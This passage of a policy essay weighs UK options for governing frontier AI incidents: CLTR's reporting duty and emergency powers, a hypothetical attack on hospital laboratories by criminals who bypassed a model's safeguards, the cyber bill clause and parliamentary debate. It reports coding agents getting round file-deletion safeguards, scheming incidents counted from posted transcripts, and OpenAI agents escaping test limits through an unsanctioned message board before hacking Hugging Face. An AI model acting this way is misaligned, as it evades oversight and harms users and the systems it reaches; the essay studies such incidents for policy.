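| 06:00 | The company confirms that the attackers are using its model and starts on a fix | The attackers have found a way round the block, and ministers consider restricting access to the model |

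Most of the benefit comes from the report at 18:00, which gives the hospitals two hours' warning and saves officials a night of guessing. This depends on the legal deadline for reporting. If a British law allowed 24 hours, the company in this example could meet the deadline and still report after the damage was done. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar incident regime for the United States, in which companies would notify a government agency about incidents and involve it in changing their security procedures afterwards.

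The powers help only if the company notices the attack and someone in government reads the report on a Friday evening, understands it and knows which hospitals to call. Rehearsals would improve the odds of that more than any clause in an Act, so CLTR had good reason to put preparation alongside response.

A responsible company would often do all this without an order, because no AI company wants the blame for cancelled hospital operations. An order matters most when the company doubts that its model caused the disruption, or when it wants to help but fears that customers will sue it for handing over their data, in which case the order protects the company as well as the hospitals.

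Restricting access at 06:00 is the most drastic and disruptive step. Thousands of businesses may rely on the model for ordinary work, and the hospitals' own security staff may be using it to find and repair the flaw. If ministers restrict access because of a mistaken report, they cause a second emergency.

### When ministers could act, and who would check them

CLTR reserved the emergency powers for acute incidents and the reporting duty for serious ones. An Act would have to define "acute" and "serious" precisely. The right threshold for an order depends on how much harm it would do if it were mistaken. An unnecessary demand for records wastes a few hours of a company's time, so a reasonable suspicion of serious harm should be enough to justify demanding records. Ordering a company to change a working product needs stronger evidence. Ministers should restrict access to a model only when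 serious damage is under way or about to happen, and milder orders have failed or would clearly be too slow.

The wording of an emergency power affects which incidents it covers. The shutdown power that MPs proposed in 2026 would have applied when an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Six broken laboratories might not meet that test, but they would more easily meet the Civil Contingencies Act's test of serious damage to human welfare, which can cover disruption to health services.

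Emergency powers that take effect within hours leave no time for Parliament to vote first, so most of the checks have to come afterwards. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and a court can review them. An AI law could include both checks. It could also require ministers to publish their reasons once the danger had passed and to compensate businesses that lost access because of a mistake. Without such checks, a minister could use a security incident as a pretext to block a model only because it was embarrassing the government.

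CLTR's proposed strategy would help settle in advance which minister decides and who advises them. But a strategy does not bind a minister the way a statute does, so Parliament would need to write the checks into the Act.

### Companies and models outside Britain

The strongest objection to these powers is that they would not cover most frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, noted that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside UK jurisdiction. The committee still listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in UK law.

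The reach of these powers would depend on the company's presence in Britain. A company with a London office and British customers has staff and revenue within reach of the courts, so it would probably obey an order to hand over records. It might resist an order to weaken its product for customers in other countries. In the hospital case, only that kind of order would help if the attackers were abroad, because cutting off British users would not stop them. A company with no British presence could ignore ministers, and they would then have to ask its home government to act.

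Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to contain. The committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more of them and that they are difficult to control after release. Ministers could order British cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model, and perhaps make websites remove it, but they could not recall the copies on criminals' computers.

Ministers relied on this objection when they rejected an emergency "kill switch" in September 2026. They argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), which relayed a BBC report. Only a week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national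 security. In December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further and called an AI law "not something any one country could pass", according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

The objection is convincing against a power to block access within Britain, at least for attacks from abroad. That power was the weakest part of CLTR's plan, though it attracted the most attention. It would be more useful against harm that starts in Britain, such as a faulty agent installed by British power companies. The objection is much weaker against the rest of the plan. An incident report from California is as useful as one from London, and rehearsals, backup systems and quick repairs protect a hospital wherever the attackers are and whoever made their model.

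### Rival designs for the bill

The Tony Blair Institute wanted a narrow bill on frontier safety and an AISI that stayed out of regulation. Companies may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. But in the hospital case, AISI might already understand the model well and somebody else would still have to give the orders. The institute also warned that nobody agreed on which risks were most pressing or what the law should require, and that developers knew far more than governments did. CLTR's emergency powers partly avoid this problem, because ministers could demand the records of an attack already under way without first working out which capabilities are dangerous.

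In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie and colleagues proposed a new, flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator sets broad aims, like keeping a model secure against misuse, and leaves each company to show how it meets them. The regulator could have asked the Californian company months earlier how it detected criminal agents and how fast it could shut them down. This would do more to prevent the attack than the powers CLTR proposes. But the regulator would take longer to set up and would need many of the same scarce experts as AISI.

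The campaign group ControlAI wanted to stop the most dangerous AI systems from being built. UnHerd (2026) reported that Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the group's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, in early September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* would also require ministers to list automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant", meaning work that makes superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. It defines this research as an attempt to have AI systems, acting with "material autonomy", do a substantial part of AI development, from choosing hypotheses to training and testing new models.

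If superintelligence is as dangerous as ControlAI believes, CLTR's emergency powers would come much too late, because ordering a company to act is useless once nobody can control its system. But a British ban would not bind AI companies in California or China, so it would depend on other countries even more than CLTR's plan does. It would also do little about the attack on the laboratories, which requires only a capable model and a criminal who has bypassed its safeguards.

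## Loss of control and the narrower powers sought in 2026

In early 2026 CLTR returned to a danger it had described in 2023, that people might lose control of an AI system. According to its list of publications, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI*, it released a prototype Loss of Control Observatory on 2 February and a report, *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, on 3 February. By then Labour's AI bill, for which CLTR had designed its emergency powers, had been delayed until May at the earliest.

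*Scheming in the wild*, by CLTR researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), defines loss of control as a system operating outside any human's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The researchers found nothing that serious. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend, and for lesser behaviour that might lead to it, such as ignoring an instruction. They saw coding agents get round safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important files as a result. An agent that did the same inside a power grid or a military system could cause a catastrophe.

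Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted governments to use real incidents to design safeguards and to decide when to step in. Officials might begin by meeting the model's developer. If an incident threatened national security, they might as a last resort use emergency powers, which UK ministers did not yet have.

### Counting incidents from public posts

The Observatory tries to find incidents without help from AI companies, so CLTR's researchers collect screenshots and chat logs that people post online. Other databases rely heavily on news stories and can take weeks to add a case. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, but an emergency team might need to know within hours.

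For the prototype, Shaffer Shane and colleagues analysed more than 183,000 transcripts from X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, an average of about 116 a month. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Eastern Eye reported that it passed 300 in July 2026, almost twice the June figure.

Publicity alone probably does not explain the early rise, because posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7-fold. But people were also giving AI agents far more work, which could account for the rise even if no agent behaved worse. Researchers would need the number of incidents per task to rule that out, and only the companies could supply it. Screenshots can also be faked, and people who post about AI on X are not typical users. The Observatory is good evidence that behaviour previously seen in experiments also happens in ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence of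 how fast that behaviour is spreading.

The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that AISI funds the project. The government is paying CLTR to gather some of the information from social media that CLTR wants companies to report by law. CLTR has an interest in the results, since a rising count strengthens its case for that law.

The method relies on transcripts that members of the public post, so it cannot detect what happens inside a company. In July 2026, for example, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what reporting requirements applied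 to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

### From the risk register to an incident plan

On 20 February, 17 days after CLTR published its report on loss of control, an MP asked the government whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The register is the public list of emergencies for which the UK prepares. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, but he made no promise about loss of control.

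Andy Burnham's government, which succeeded Starmer's that summer, took the possibility of a sudden emergency more seriously but was slow to settle on a response. In September peers called for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee chair in a letter that month that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

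On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament what had been agreed so far (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Officials were working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber attacks, on a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to have near misses identified and reported. AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

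The first two measures resemble CLTR's 2024 and 2025 proposals for rehearsed emergency plans and incident reporting. But the statement put no new duty on any developer. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks, though they were free to ignore that advice.

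Narayan also disclosed that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, which implies that it could not count on that access. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, and the talks suggest that ministers saw a wider problem. The government did retain access, at least for that generation of models, without using any legal power.

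### A clause for suppliers to essential services

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment to the cyber bill. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water. It also brings in data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's modest purpose of helping government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent a recurrence. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

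Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, thought it went much further. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models and punish those that refused. The clause could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used the developer's model.

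Both accounts may be right, because a minister with a modest purpose can still take a power that would allow a successor to do much more. In February 2024 CLTR suggested using secondary legislation for the most urgent duties on developers but did not name an Act that could authorise it, and this bill could become that Act.

The clause partly addresses CLTR's oldest objection to sector-based regulation, which is that no regulator has authority over the company that trains a general-purpose model. Under Smith's reading, a rule about energy supply could extend to a developer that supplies an energy company. But the developer's obligations would still depend on who its customers were.

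In a case like the Hugging Face incident, ministers' powers under the clause would depend on who OpenAI's British customers were. If an energy company relied on OpenAI's models heavily enough to make OpenAI a critical supplier, ministers might be able to inspect OpenAI and require further tests. If the customers were all shops and students, the clause would give ministers no power over OpenAI, although its agents would be just as capable of hacking a hospital. CLTR's proposed reporting duty would instead depend on how serious the incident was.

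An energy company can download an open-weight model without telling its developer, who might then become a critical supplier without selling anything or knowing about it. If the developer also has no presence in Britain, ministers would do better to regulate the energy company, which can choose another model.

Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, given how wide the power is. The promised consultation would only partly make up for the short scrutiny, because Parliament can reject regulations but can almost never amend them.

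Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November. The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the government was still promising to pass it and planned another amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office.

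### Ten gaps in the law

MPs wanted more than the clause. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had opened an inquiry on 13 October and intended to compare the bill's protections with the evidence it heard. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) lists the first witnesses as former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI and senior officials. CLTR was not on those panels. Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered "I cannot assure the committee" when MPs asked about rogue AI.

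The committee published its report on 18 November. Four of its ten gaps correspond, at least roughly, to CLTR's main requests:

| CLTR's request | UK law at the end of November 2026 | The committee's position |
|---|---|---|
| Model access for AISI | No duty; each company decides | A critical gap: no statutory powers for access |
| Developer reporting of large training runs and risk assessments | No duty | A related gap: developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release |
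| Incident reporting by AI companies | No general duty on developers; operators of essential services must report serious cyber incidents | A critical gap: no mandatory incident reporting |
| Emergency powers over AI companies | Only general emergency law, which does not mention AI | A critical gap: no power to restrict or halt deployment |

The committee's concerns and CLTR's requests match least closely on developer reporting. The committee was concerned with whether a company had evidence that its finished model was safe. Providing that evidence would demand more of the company than CLTR's request, but at a later stage.

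The other six gaps were:

- no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- weak controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights
- inadequate liability and redress for people who suffer harm
- too little protection for whistleblowers

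The third of these would apply directly to the Hugging Face incident, which began in a test. A law that applied only once a company put a model on sale would not have covered it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which is broader than any of CLTR's four requests. A company could report every incident promptly, give AISI full access and still release a dangerous model. A duty to prevent harm could make that release a breach. However, a court would have to decide what a careful developer should have foreseen, which is difficult in a field where developers themselves are often surprised. The committee recognised that each of its approaches had limits on its own, and wanted ministers to combine the duty with targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

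### Whether a law would cost Britain new models

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law on frontier AI on 6 December because Britain might lose access to the newest models as a result. According to Constantin, Reynolds also thought that a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, and that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

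Losing access would do harm because the government's defences increasingly depend on these models. Narayan told Parliament that officials in two pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. If British defenders received each new model a few months after everyone else, attackers elsewhere could use it against British systems before anyone in Britain could use it to check them for vulnerabilities.

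Smith cites the best available figures, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She attributes the British delays to "regulatory friction".

Neither figure measures the effect of a British frontier AI law, because Britain did not have one. Something else must account for the 7%, perhaps data protection or online safety law, or a company's decision to launch at home first. The EU figure is more relevant, since the EU regulates these models directly. Releases were delayed or absent there about four percentage points more often than in Britain, though 89% still arrived on time. The EU's other digital laws may explain some of that gap, so the AI Act's share could be smaller.

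That is reassuring, but it does not fully answer Reynolds's objection. The figures count a short delay the same as a model that never arrived, and a minor update the same as a major new system. If the delays fell mainly on the most capable models, 4% of releases could matter a great deal. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a company might accept rules from the EU that it would not accept from Britain, and its response to a future British law cannot be predicted from past delays.

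Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the point about having no one to regulate, because a foreign company with British customers has sales to lose. It is less persuasive about AISI, to which developers now sometimes give models before releasing them anywhere. A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain could give AISI a firmer right to test them but delay its access, because a company could launch in the United States first and send AISI the model months later, when it was ready to sell it in Britain.

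Even so, a statutory duty would set a minimum for any company that refused access, and AISI could still negotiate earlier access with the rest. It is reasonable to worry that the cooperative companies would offer less once the law set a minimum, and ministers would have to judge that risk without good evidence.

The objection is much weaker against incident reporting, because a company that must report a serious incident does not have to delay a launch, hand over a model or wait for approval. A developer seems unlikely to give up the British market to avoid sending such a report, particularly when it must already file similar reports in the EU. Reynolds's argument is a reason for caution about compulsory testing, but ministers could accept all of it and still require developers to report incidents.

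Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the government's own clause. If Smith is right about its scope, ministers were asking Parliament for power to require tests from foreign developers seven weeks before Reynolds called compulsory testing counter-productive. The two positions are compatible if ministers intend to use the clause only for suppliers to essential services, in which case the regulations need to make that limit clear.

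### Leverage in a country with few developers

Reynolds's alternative was for countries to act together. CLTR's December 2025 report, *Securing a seat at the table*, had considered how Britain could make its voice on frontier AI stronger and more distinctive in such efforts. Britain has few frontier developers of its own that it could threaten to restrict. But it has AISI, whose expertise other governments want, and it will hold the G20 presidency in 2027.

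Burnham set out his plans for the presidency on 30 November. He wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles: humans can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the experts might work inside the companies. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami.

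Burnham was responding partly to a letter from AISI, which believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also reported that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He said his intervention had come from conversations with AISI, AI companies and other leaders. He did not mention CLTR in that account, although the second and third principles are close to what it had requested. Byrne thought the principles echoed his own committee's report.

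An international agreement would avoid much of the problem Reynolds described, since a company could not escape the rules by launching elsewhere first. But it would need the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails, provided it gets both countries on board. The compact in Burnham's plan would be an agreement between governments, and even a full treaty does not create duties for companies in British law until Parliament passes legislation. Britain will still need an Act if the principles on incident reporting and independent checks are to bind developers, though it could time the Act to match similar laws abroad.
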